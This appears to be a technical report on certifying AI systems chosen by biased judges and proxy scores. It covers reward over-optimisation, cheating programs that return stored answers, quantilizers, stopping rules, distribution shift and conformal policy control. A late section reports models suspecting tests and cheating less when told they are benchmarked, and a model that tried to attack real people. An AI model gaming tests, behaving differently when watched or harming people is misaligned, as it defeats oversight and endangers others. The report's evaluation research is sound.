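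*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) drops that last requirement. Several language-model judges score every case, and people audit only some. The method audits at random until it has at least 30 human labels. It then learns to predict human labels from the judges' scores, and audits most often where those predictions are least certain. Its confidence sequence is valid even if the judges are biased or make the same mistakes, as long as every case has a known, positive probability of being audited. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots' answers, it needed about 870 human labels for an interval 0.10 wide, compared with 1,100 for the best existing method. The interval is for the average human label, so a tester could use it to check one candidate against a fixed bar.

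A judge's scores alone can't show that it is unbiased because, by the two-worlds argument, a perfect judge could produce exactly the same scores as a biased one. Audits can provide this evidence. If 299 random audits of one program's outputs all agree with the judge, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the judge is wrong on fewer than 1 percent of that program's outputs. Each program needs its own audits because the judge's bias can differ between programs. To make the same claim about 20 programs at once, with 95 percent confidence overall, the tester needs 597 audits of each, or about 12,000 in total.

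### If the bias has a known limit

Those audits provide a limit on the bias, and such a limit makes the judge's scores usable on their own. Let qᵢ be candidate i's average proxy score over the whole population of tests, and suppose that it is within b of the true value pᵢ for every candidate. If the tester has certified, on the proxy score, that candidate î is within ε of the best, then for the truly best candidate i*,

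$$p_{\hat\imath} \ \ge\ q_{\hat\imath} - b \ \ge\ q_{i^*} - \varepsilon - b \ \ge\ p_{i^*} - \varepsilon - 2b.$$

The chosen candidate is therefore within ε + 2b of the best on the outcome people care about. The worst case occurs when the judge overrates the chosen candidate by b and underrates the best one by b. With ε at 0.05 and b at 0.02, the certified tolerance is 0.09. More proxy scores can shrink ε, but the tolerance cannot go below 2b, or 0.04 here. The limit on a linear model's misfit had the same effect. If the limit b comes from audits, the chance that it is wrong counts towards δ.

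The tolerance can be smaller if the tester knows more about the bias. A judge that may overrate candidates by up to b but never underrates them adds only b to the tolerance, and a bias that is the same for every candidate adds nothing. When the candidate is tested against a fixed bar, only the chosen candidate's bias matters, so the tester can raise the bar by b. If b is 0.02, the pass rate measured by the judge has to exceed 0.72 to certify a true pass rate of 0.70.

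*Beyond Static Bias*, by Lu, Hong and colleagues (2026), combines cheap and accurate tests by using a known limit, b, on the cheap test's bias. The margin around a cheap score is the usual sampling error plus b. The tester can drop any candidate that is clearly worse than the leader even with this wider margin, so only the close rivals need accurate tests. If b is 0.02, for example, a program that the judge scores well over 0.04 below the leader can't be the best.

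Lu and colleagues also consider judges whose bias limit shrinks with use, for example through calibration. Their algorithm runs extra tests with the judge when these should shrink the limit enough to be worthwhile, and otherwise switches to accurate tests. It assumes the tester knows in advance how fast the limit shrinks. By the two-worlds argument, the tester can't learn this from the judge's scores and has to rely on audits or past experience.

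### When the auditors share the judge's errors

All of these methods treat the auditors' verdicts as correct. Ao and colleagues acknowledge that human auditors can disagree or prefer certain writing styles, and leave the problem to future work. Inverse-probability weighting corrects the judge's scores towards the auditors' verdicts, so it does not remove errors that the judge and the auditors share.

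Suppose B's confident explanations also persuade the auditors. For every 1,000 outputs of B, the judge passes 170 that are wrong. If the auditors would accept 80 percent of those, they would reject only 34, and the correction would be (20 − 34)/1,000 = −0.014 instead of −0.15. B's corrected pass rate would then be about 0.84, above A's 0.80. In this example, B scores higher than A whenever the auditors overlook more than about 59 percent of the errors that the judge passed. The intervals would still be valid for the auditors' verdicts, but more audits would only increase confidence in the worse program.

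Using a second language model as the auditor makes this more likely because different language models often make highly correlated errors, as Gao and colleagues note. Agreement between two such models is weak evidence that either is right. The impossibility result also applies to auditors. If their bias could be anything, no number of their verdicts can show which program is really better. But if their bias is at most *a* for every candidate, a near-best certificate based on their verdicts holds for the true outcome with a tolerance of ε + 2*a*.

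To estimate a, the tester needs a check that doesn't share the auditors' weaknesses. This is easy for date conversion, because the tester can start with known dates, write them in various formats and compare each program's output with the original. The tester can also mix outputs known to be wrong, with confident explanations, into the auditors' work and count how many they accept. If nobody can check an output independently, as with a long-term plan, the tester may be unable to bound the auditors' bias.

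## How far to optimise an imperfect objective

The limits on bias in the previous section held for every candidate. Such a limit is hard to keep when a system searches intensively, because the search tends to select the candidates that the proxy score overrates most. The winner's bias then depends on how many candidates the system considered, and a near-best score can itself be a sign that the proxy overrates the winner.

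Suppose an AI system writes date-conversion programs. For 999 in 1,000, the score equals the true pass rate, and these rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rest return stored answers, so they score 1 but never work in use. The tester keeps the top scorer of n programs. With probability 0.999ⁿ, none of the n returns stored answers, and the winner's true pass rate then averages n/(n + 1). Otherwise the winner's true pass rate is 0, so its overall average is 0.999ⁿ × n/(n + 1).

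| Programs compared | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

With 1,000 programs, we can correctly certify that the winner's score is within 0.05 of the best score, but there is a 63 percent chance that the winner is a program that cheats.

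This rise and fall is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models of the GPT-3 family. Human judgements are expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for human opinion, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised against the smaller ones. The large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gain followed

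$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, α measures the initial benefit and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors take over. They chose this formula from results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. Because d grows very slowly with n, the gain can decline slowly as n increases. If the peak were at 100 proposals, a quarter of the gain would be lost by about 9,300 and all of it by about 5 million. In the date-conversion example, the gain is gone by about 700 proposals. Training the proxy on more comparisons gave better results and less over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that training methods with no separate reward model have the same problem.

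### Noise, extremes and exploits

The mildest cause is noise. Suppose that true quality and scoring errors are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. A program that scores 0.10 above average is then expected to be only 0.05 better than average. Selecting harder for high scores still improves true quality, but by less than the scores rise. Gao and colleagues conclude that noise of this kind can't explain the falls they observed.

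Rarer, larger errors can eliminate the whole gain from selecting the top scorer. If one test run in 1,000 malfunctions and records a perfect score whatever the program's quality, the winner among 5,000 programs almost certainly got its score from a malfunction, so on average it is no better than a program picked at random. It is also no worse on average, because a better program is always at least as likely to win as a worse one.

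True value can fall below that level when the errors depend on the output. A score may agree with the goal on ordinary outputs but not on extreme ones. For example, a judge may favour detailed explanations, which help the reader up to a point and then make the answer hard to find. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) constructs such a case from 60,000 responses to one prompt. The proxy score matched the true reward except among the top scorers, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. If this affects the top 5 percent, the highest-scoring of 50 responses comes from that group 92 percent of the time. With about 50 or more responses, a selection rule that favoured high scores less strongly gave 10 percent more true reward than keeping the top scorer.

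A program that returns stored answers, by contrast, exploits a flaw in the test and is not an extreme version of a good date converter. A system that understands the test can produce such a program directly, even if ordinary proposals rarely include one. Running more tests on each program reduces noise but doesn't address misleading extremes or exploits.

If the curve always had a single peak, a tester could safely stop as soon as true value began to fall. The curve for best-of-n has at most one turning point if true value rises with the score up to some point and falls after it. Khalaf and colleagues state this as a theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose the programs in the lower half by score are good, as are those between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles, and the rest are worthless. The chance that the winner is good then falls from 60 percent with one proposal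 to 39 percent with three, rises to 95 percent with 50, and falls to 37 percent with 1,000.

### Stopping before further gain might hurt

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically and derives a stopping rule from the explanation. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions and receives a reward for each. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

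If a cleaning robot can sweep, polish or wait, we can describe each of its policies by the share of time it gives to each activity. The possible policies then form a triangle whose corners are the policies that do only one thing. In general, the coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The possible policies then form a polytope, a shape with flat faces in many dimensions.

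A policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action. Every reward function therefore corresponds to the direction in this space in which total reward rises fastest. Karwowski and colleagues project the directions of the proxy and the true reward onto the space that contains the polytope, and use the angle between them to measure how far apart the two rewards are. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

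Suppose the proxy gives the robot 2 points per hour of polishing, 1 for sweeping and 0 for waiting, while the owner's true reward is 1 for polishing, 2 for sweeping and 0 for waiting. The angle between them is 60 degrees. The robot starts by giving a third of its time to each activity. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to replace waiting with polishing, which also raises the true reward from 1 to 1.33. When no waiting time is left, the robot is at an edge of the triangle and can raise the proxy only by replacing sweeping with polishing, which lowers the true reward back to 1.

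The same thing happens in larger polytopes. Inside the shape, moving in the proxy's direction raises the true reward whenever the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is less than 90 degrees. At each face the path has to turn, and the proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks. Each turn makes the true reward more likely to start falling.

The stopping rule requires a limit, θ, on the angle between proxy and true reward. The agent stops before the first step for which

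$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin\theta \,\lVert R_1 \rVert.$$

Here J₁ is a policy's total proxy reward, η is the policy's position in the polytope, and R₁ is the projected proxy reward. If φ is the angle between the step and the proxy's direction, the left side equals ‖R₁‖ cos φ. A true reward within θ of the proxy can be at an angle of up to φ + θ from the step, and the step lowers that reward only if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. This is possible exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ. So no true reward within θ of the proxy can fall before the agent stops, but at least one would fall on the next step.

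For the robot, the threshold is sin 60° × √2, or 1.22. Replacing waiting with polishing gains 0.67 over a distance of 0.47, or 1.41 per unit of distance. This is above the threshold, so the robot makes the change. Replacing sweeping with polishing gains only 0.71 per unit of distance, so the robot stops at the edge, where the true reward peaks.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated worlds, such as grids, cliffs and trees, with randomly chosen true rewards and proxies at various angles from them. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 runs. When given the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented every fall. But it also gave up true reward, with average losses ranging from 10 percent in randomly generated worlds to 44 percent in cliff worlds. In the random worlds the median loss was only about 0.1 percent, so a minority of runs accounted for most of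 the loss. Losses tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

### Two reasons to stop

Most of the stopping rules in this report end the search when little gain remains, but Karwowski and colleagues' rule ends it when improving the proxy further might make the true objective worse, even if the proxy could still improve a lot. The robot example shows how far apart these stopping points can be. The last column covers the case where the proxy is correct, which a 60-degree limit also allows.

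| When the robot stops | Sweeping, polishing, waiting | Proxy reward | True reward if sweeping is worth more | True reward if the proxy is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| When further gain might hurt | 33%, 67%, 0% | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| When only 0.05 of gain remains | 5%, 95%, 0% | 1.95 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| When no gain remains | 0%, 100%, 0% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

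A certificate with a tolerance of 0.05 on the proxy sends the robot to the third row, where it has lost most of what it gained. The cautious rule stops at the second row even if the proxy is right, in which case the robot gives up a sixth of the available reward. The robot cannot tell from the proxy rewards which column it is in.

The tolerance rule can also stop before the cautious rule does. Suppose the robot must spend at least a third of its time sweeping, and can move only another 2 percent of its time from waiting to polishing. That would add 0.04 to the proxy, so a rule with a tolerance of 0.05 stops the optimisation. The cautious rule allows this last step because it is safe for every true reward within the angle.

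The rule's protection depends on the designers' estimate of θ. If they believed the angle was below 30 degrees, the threshold would be below 0.71 and the robot would go on polishing until it had lost its whole gain. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may give no protection if the limit on the angle is too small. Too large a limit is safe, but it makes the robot stop before it has gained all it safely could. They suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data behind the proxy, or from expert judgements of the true reward.

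They also propose using the rule to decide when to ask for help. When the next step might lower the true reward, the agent asks for more information about that reward, uses it to improve the proxy and narrow the angle, and then continues. If the angle shrinks to zero, the agent reaches the best policy for the true reward without that reward falling along the way. This could save expert time, because the agent asks only when the remaining doubt affects its next step. But the rule needs each policy's position in the polytope, which takes a lot of work to estimate in a large problem.

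### Why a small average error isn't enough

Developers usually judge a learned reward by its average error on typical outputs. In the date-conversion example, the score's average error is only 0.001, yet the program with the highest score is worthless. The error is concentrated in very few programs, which keeps the average low, but the search favours those programs.

Huang and colleagues analyse this with the root-mean-square error, s, over the base distribution. Write e for the error on a single output, B for the base distribution and P for the distribution after selection. Then

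$$\mathbb{E}_P|e| = \mathbb{E}_B\left[\frac{P}{B}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{P}{B}\right]\,\mathbb{E}_B[e^2]} \le \sqrt{N}\, s.$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because choosing the best of N raises no output's probability more than N-fold. In the example, s is 0.032, so the limit on the winner's average error reaches 1 at N = 1,000 and no longer guarantees anything. Huang and colleagues prove that the growth with √N is real, since for any N there are cases in which best-of-N falls short by about that much, up to logarithmic factors.

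No selection method can remove the problem entirely. Let C be the average of P/B for the good policy that the tester hopes to match, which measures how rare that policy's outputs are under the base distribution. Huang and colleagues show that for every method there is a case in which it falls short of that policy by at least ¼·√C·s. If the average error s is 0.01 and C is 10,000, the shortfall is at least 0.25. A small average error is therefore reassuring only when good outputs are already fairly common under the base distribution.

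### Choosing the number of proposals

A small N may miss the good outputs, and a large one finds the proxy's errors. For true rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues limit the shortfall of best-of-N, leaving out constants, to

$$\frac{C \ln(1/s)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,s.$$

The two terms balance when N is about (C ln(1/s)/s)^(2/3). With C = 10, N is about 280 proposals for an error of s = 0.01 and 1,700 for s = 0.001, so a more accurate proxy justifies searching more proposals. But the best N varies from prompt to prompt, and Huang and colleagues caution that it may be impossible to know in practice.

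Their own algorithm sets the selection pressure separately from N, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. They compared it with best-of-N on primary-school maths problems, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 proposals per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to taking one proposal at random.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | Huang and colleagues' algorithm |
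|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Best-of-N did real harm only with the weakest reward model. With the two largest, the safeguard made no clear difference.

Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-N using different measures in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They judge an answer by its win rate, which is how often it beats a random proposal, and a proxy by how often it orders two random proposals wrongly. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method, up to a logarithmic factor, but it still over-optimises when N is too large. To prevent this, they generate N proposals and pick one at random from the top N/M, which makes the method a quantilizer with a top fraction of 1/M.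 The error term is then proportional to M, so the tester can raise N without increasing it.

In the date-conversion example, picking at random from the top 5 percent gives an average true value of about 0.96, no matter how many programs are available. Keeping the top scorer never does better than 0.94, and does much worse if the tester misjudges N. But the tester still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual method where over-optimisation isn't a concern.

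The right amount of optimisation also depends on how much the proxy's training data reveals. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a proxy trained on M comparisons between responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with spread σ. Any system that uses this data and stays within a KL divergence of K from the base distribution can improve the average true reward by at most

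$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of the responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve lies only about σ√(2 ln 2M) above the average. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about 40 percent. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − 1, the useful number of proposals grows roughly as a power of the number of comparisons.

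Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human opinion and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results. But the theory accounts for missing data and noisy labels, not exploits, so it can't show when programs with stored answers will start to score highest.

Over-optimisation also occurs in robot control. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that increasing N, the number of candidate actions, increasingly favoured actions with over-optimistic scores. With N fixed at 75, the researchers tried choosing among the candidates at random, favouring higher scores. This helped modestly, but no single strength of preference was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations. *From Curiosity to Caution*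 (2026) cites earlier findings that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation without eliminating it.

A tester who can audit true outcomes can use a more direct method, Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm. It takes a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores and calculates the n at which true reward stops rising in best-of-n selection. But the sample has to include the outputs that a hard search would pick. Half of all best-of-1,000 winners come from the top 0.07 percent by proxy score, and 10,000 random audits would include only about seven outputs from that group.

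Auditing the winners themselves avoids this. The tester can run best-of-n many times at each of several values of n, say 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and audit the winner of each run. Each value of n is a candidate and each audit is a test, so the earlier procedures apply unchanged. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the naive method needs 4,061 audits for each of the four values. The resulting certificate applies to the true outcome even if the proxy is flawed, as long as the auditors are right and the system is used on requests similar to those tested.

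### Setting the limit from measured error

One proposal in alignment research is to limit how hard a system may optimise according to the measured quality of its learned goal. The proposal uses a generalisation bound, which is a limit on the average error over all cases of a given kind. A tester can calculate it from labelled cases not used in training.

1. Draw outputs at random from the base distribution and audit each one thoroughly.
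2. Use the results to find a limit, k, on the learned goal's average error, at the chosen confidence level.
3. Choose a quantilizer's top fraction, η, as Carey does, so that the guaranteed true value (the average score minus k/η) is as large as possible.

Here the tester measures k instead of guessing at hidden costs. Suppose the tester audits 3,000 random date-conversion programs and finds three cheats. With 95 percent confidence, the average error is at most k = 0.0026. The best choice is then about the top 7 percent, which guarantees a true value of about 0.93. If 6,000 audits had found no errors, k would be 0.0005, and the tester could use the top 3 percent with a guarantee of about 0.97.

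A more elaborate version learns a probability distribution over possible goals and chooses the policy that does best under the worst goal compatible with the bound. The result is often a quantilizer, but it may avoid the very highest scorers if their scores are too uncertain.

The online post *Structural Risk Minimization* makes a related proposal for an agent that learns from correctly labelled moral problems. If the agent chooses among H policies using m labelled problems, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's error rate over all problems is at most its error rate on the labelled ones plus

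$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2H/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The agent considers larger and larger sets of policies, and stops when a larger set can no longer improve the total. With 1,000 problems and δ at 0.05, going from 1,000 policies to a million raises the extra term only from 0.073 to 0.094. Best-of-N, by contrast, can increase harm by up to a factor of N. The growth is slower here because the labels are correct, so the agent can go wrong only by fitting noise. A search on a flawed score can find outputs that the score wrongly rates highly, and its chance of doing so can grow in proportion to the number of outputs it considers.

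Both proposals need a bound that the tester knows and that still holds for the outputs the search finds. Like quantilizers in general, the first proposal covers only independent draws from the base distribution. If the system revises its drafts or learns from its scores, the tester could audit the revised outputs instead, but would have to restart the audit whenever the system improved.

*Structural Risk Minimization* likewise assumes that the labelled problems resemble those the agent will meet, which the post acknowledges is unrealistic. One reader suggested testing statistically whether new problems differ from the labelled ones, and asking people for fresh labels when they do. That would catch unfamiliar problems, but it would not reveal an exploit that is a new answer to a familiar problem.

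## When conditions change after testing

Every certificate so far assumes that the test inputs resemble the inputs the solution will receive in use. The naive method's proof relies on this assumption when it applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a program's observed pass rate is likely to be from its average over the inputs the tester samples from. If users' inputs come from a different distribution, the inequality still holds for the tester's inputs, but it doesn't bound the pass rate users will see. Confidence sequences and likelihood ratio rules rely on the same assumption. Statisticians call a difference between test conditions and conditions in use a distribution shift.

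### How much a shift can cost

If the shift has a known limit, a simple correction accounts for it. The usual measure is the total variation distance, d, which is the smallest share of test cases you would have to replace to make the tests match conditions in use. If results lie between 0 and 1, replacing that share can change a candidate's average by at most d.

Write pᵢ for candidate i's true value in the tests and uᵢ for its average result in use. Suppose the tester has certified candidate î as within ε of the best in the tests, and let i* be the best candidate in use. Then

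$$u_{\hat\imath} \ \ge\ p_{\hat\imath} - d \ \ge\ p_{i^*} - \varepsilon - d \ \ge\ u_{i^*} - \varepsilon - 2d.$$

The tolerance grows from ε to ε + 2d, just as it grew to ε + 2b for a judge with a bias of at most b. If the test uses a fixed bar, the tester can again raise it, this time by d.

This correction can greatly increase the number of tests needed. To guarantee a tolerance of 0.05 in use when d is 0.02, the tester has to certify a tolerance of 0.01 in the tests, which takes 25 times as many tests as certifying 0.05. If d is 0.025 or more, no number of tests can guarantee a tolerance of 0.05 in use.

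A small shift does the most damage when it affects cases where the candidates disagree. Suppose program A reads an ambiguous date such as 3/4 with the month first, and program B reads it with the day first. Suppose also that most of the customers in the tests are American, but most of the customers after deployment are European.

| Inputs | Share in tests | Share in use | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
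| Unambiguous dates | 90% | 90% | 95% right | 95% right |
| Ambiguous, month first | 8% | 2% | all right | all wrong |
| Ambiguous, day first | 2% | 8% | all wrong | all right |
| **Pass rate in tests** | | | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| **Pass rate in use** | | | 87.5% | 93.5% |

Only 6 percent of the cases have changed, but the gap between the programs has shifted by 12 points, the most the correction allows. With ε and δ both at 0.05, a sound procedure picks A at least 95 percent of the time, but A is 0.06 worse than B in use. By contrast, replacing 30 percent of the inputs with others that both programs handle equally well would change nothing, even though d would be 0.30.

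Measuring d is also hard. The text "3/4" looks the same whichever date the customer means, so an overseer who compared only the inputs might conclude that d was zero. The comparison has to include the right answers. Counting matches doesn't work for longer inputs either, because two samples of 1,000 emails may have no email in common even if they come from the same source.

### Three sources of shift

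Conditions sometimes change after testing, for example when the firm opens a European office or a new phone writes dates in a new format. The tester can't calculate this kind of shift in advance but can look for it by auditing recent cases.

A deployed solution can also change the cases it receives. Customers who find that a converter handles messy text may start pasting in whole emails. An AI agent has even more influence, because its actions help determine what it sees next. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that part of this shift is predictable. The world's response to an action is unknown, but the agent can compute exactly how much more often it will now take that action.

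Finally, a system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, even when the test requests match real ones in every way that matters to the user. For the correction to apply here, d has to cover every cue the system can detect, such as file names or the wording of a prompt. If a case is equally likely to come from the tests or from use, no method can identify its source with accuracy above (1 + d)/2. So if a system can identify the source correctly 99 percent of the time, d is at least 0.98 and the correction guarantees almost nothing. The certificate needs an upper limit on d, but asking the system to guess the source gives only a lower limit, because the system may detect more than it reports.

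### How often models suspect a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96 percent of episodes in an AISI pre-deployment test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

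The 96 percent figure means that a tester can't assume a frontier model will mistake a test for real work. It doesn't show that the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or how often the model suspects a test in real use. If a model always suspected a test and always responded to that suspicion in the same way, the certificate would still hold.

Models sometimes mistake reality for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to its task. In simulated replications, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a test. A tester certifying a system therefore shouldn't discard failures because the model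 was suspicious. Discarding every suspicious episode would be no better. At a suspicion rate of 96 percent, only four episodes in 100 would remain, and those four wouldn't be a random sample.

A second figure comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript. In 43 percent of transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. If the audit caught every such case, the model's pass rate in use could differ from its audit pass rate by up to 43 points. The difference could also be close to zero, and cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about its size or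 direction.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. These results are very tentative and come from a couple of days' work. If they are right, about 1,660 tests with that line would typically be enough to certify, with 95 percent confidence, that Fable 5.2 cheats on this task less than 10 percent of the time, even though its true rate without the line is more than three times that limit.

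*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the other direction. All six models studied at OpenAI had lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the evaluation or an incorrect one moved success rates substantially, in opposite directions. The line that peralice added partly gave away the objective, which may be why it had such a large effect.

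A certificate needs a limit on the difference between pass rates in tests and in use. OpenAI has begun to track this difference, which requires the tester to also judge some real cases. A measured limit of g can then replace d in the correction. But this limit applies only to the kinds of decision that come up often enough in real use to measure, and an overseer may worry most about rare ones.

### Reweighting old results

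When the tester knows how the mix of cases has changed, old results can still be useful. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in the tests and Q(x) its probability in use. For any result f(x),

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[f] = \sum_x Q(x) f(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,f(x) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{Q}{P}\,f\right].$$

So the tester multiplies each result by the likelihood ratio Q/P and averages as before. In the date example, month-first dates get a weight of 2/8, day-first dates 8/2, and everything else 1. Program A's reweighted pass rate is 0.855 + 0.08 × 2/8 = 0.875, which is its true rate in use.

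Large weights make the estimate noisy. A set of n weighted results is about as informative as a smaller set of unweighted results, whose size is roughly n divided by the average squared weight. Here, the 1,000 tests are about as informative as 816 unweighted ones. If day-first dates had made up only 0.1 percent of the tests, their weight would have been 80 and the equivalent number would have been about 137. The estimate would then have depended heavily on the one day-first date that 1,000 tests would contain on average.

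If use includes cases that the tests never covered, P is zero for those cases and the ratio is undefined, so weighting can't make up for the missing results. The tester can give only a range, as wide as the untested share of use. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example in which 20 percent of an AI agent's runs are of a kind with no calibration data. The other runs contribute 0.445 to the agent's success rate, so the rate lies between 0.445 and 0.645. The true rate was 0.525. Extrapolating from the runs with data gave 0.431, which is below the possible range.

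### Conformal Policy Control

An AI system that changes its own behaviour can compute the likelihood ratios between its new and old behaviour exactly, and it can avoid actions for which the ratio is too large. Prinster and colleagues' method uses this to deploy a new policy based on data from an old, safe one.

Suppose an older model, the safe policy π₀, writes date-conversion programs. A newer one, π, writes many more clever programs that work well, but also many that cheat. The method caps each program's probability under π at β times its probability under π₀, then rescales so that the total is 1:

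$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a) = \frac{\min\{\pi(a),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a)\}}{\psi}, \qquad \psi = \sum_a \min\{\pi(a),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a)\}.$$

A very small β gives back the old model, and a very large one gives the new model.

| Policy | Plain programs | Clever programs | Cheating programs | Selection pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1 |
| β = 1 | 50% | 49.5% | 0.5% | 5 |
| β = 10 | 19.6% | 78.4% | 2.0% | 20 |
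| β = 100 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% | 167 |
| New model, no cap | 10% | 40% | 50% | 500 |

At β = 10, the system writes nearly eight times as many clever programs as the old model, and only 2 percent of its programs cheat. The designers choose a risk level, α, which is the highest average harm they will accept, and the data determine β:

1. Collect programs from the old model and audit each one for harm.
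2. Start with a very small β. Weight each program by its probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the old model.
3. Add one imaginary program that does the greatest possible harm and has the largest possible weight. Calculate the weighted average harm.
4. If this average is at most α, increase β and repeat. Otherwise stop, and use the last β that passed.

The search starts from the safest policy and stops at the first failure, because picking the most aggressive policy that looks safe would favour policies whose harm the data happened to understate, much as picking the top scorer favours lucky scores.

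The imaginary program guards against harms too rare to appear in the data. Suppose α is 5 percent and the old model supplies 1,000 programs. About 37 percent of the time, none of them cheats. In that case, without the imaginary program, the method would deploy the new model with no cap, and half of its programs would cheat. With the imaginary program, β stops at about 26, and 5 percent of programs cheat. If the sample contains one cheating program, β stops at about 13, and 2.6 percent cheat.

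The system enforces the cap by rejection sampling. It draws a program from the new model and accepts it with probability min{1, βπ₀(a)/π(a)}, drawing again if it rejects. At β = 10, it accepts every honest program and one cheating program in 50, so it needs about two draws for each program it delivers. When β is small, drawing from the old model and filtering those programs is faster. Nobody has to recognise the cheating programs at this stage, because the sampler compares only the two models' probabilities for each program.

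### A limit on pressure, set from data

Each output's final probability is at most β/ψ times its probability under the original safe policy, so β/ψ limits selection pressure. As with a quantilizer, the limit applies to every possible harm, including those that nobody measured. A quantilizer's designers have to choose the top fraction, but here the audits and the stated risk level determine the pressure. The limit is always relative to the original safe policy, so the pressure doesn't multiply when the developers update the model several times.

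The imaginary program alone limits the pressure. If harm runs from 0 to 1 and the old model supplies n audited cases, the imaginary program's share of the total weight at pressure r is about r/(n + r). That share can't exceed the risk level α, so when α is small, r can't be much more than nα. With a thousand cases and a risk level of 5 percent, the pressure can be at most about 50.

More data therefore also loosens the limit. With 10,000 cases, the imaginary program would allow a pressure of about 500. For cheating, which the auditors measure, the ten or so cheating programs in the larger sample would still limit β to about 24, but no such observations limit it for a harm they don't measure. If the new model made such a harm more likely without cheating more, the limit from the larger sample could allow that harm to become hundreds of times as common as under the old model.

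### The guarantee and its assumptions

If harm L lies between 0 and B, Prinster and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha,\ B - \alpha)\,\epsilon_1,$$

where ε₁ measures the relative change in β when someone swaps one calibration case for another. The extra term is small if no single case matters much. In the example, one cheating program more or less can halve β, so the term may not be small when the harm is rare. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute when the data come from several rounds, so the practical version approximates them.

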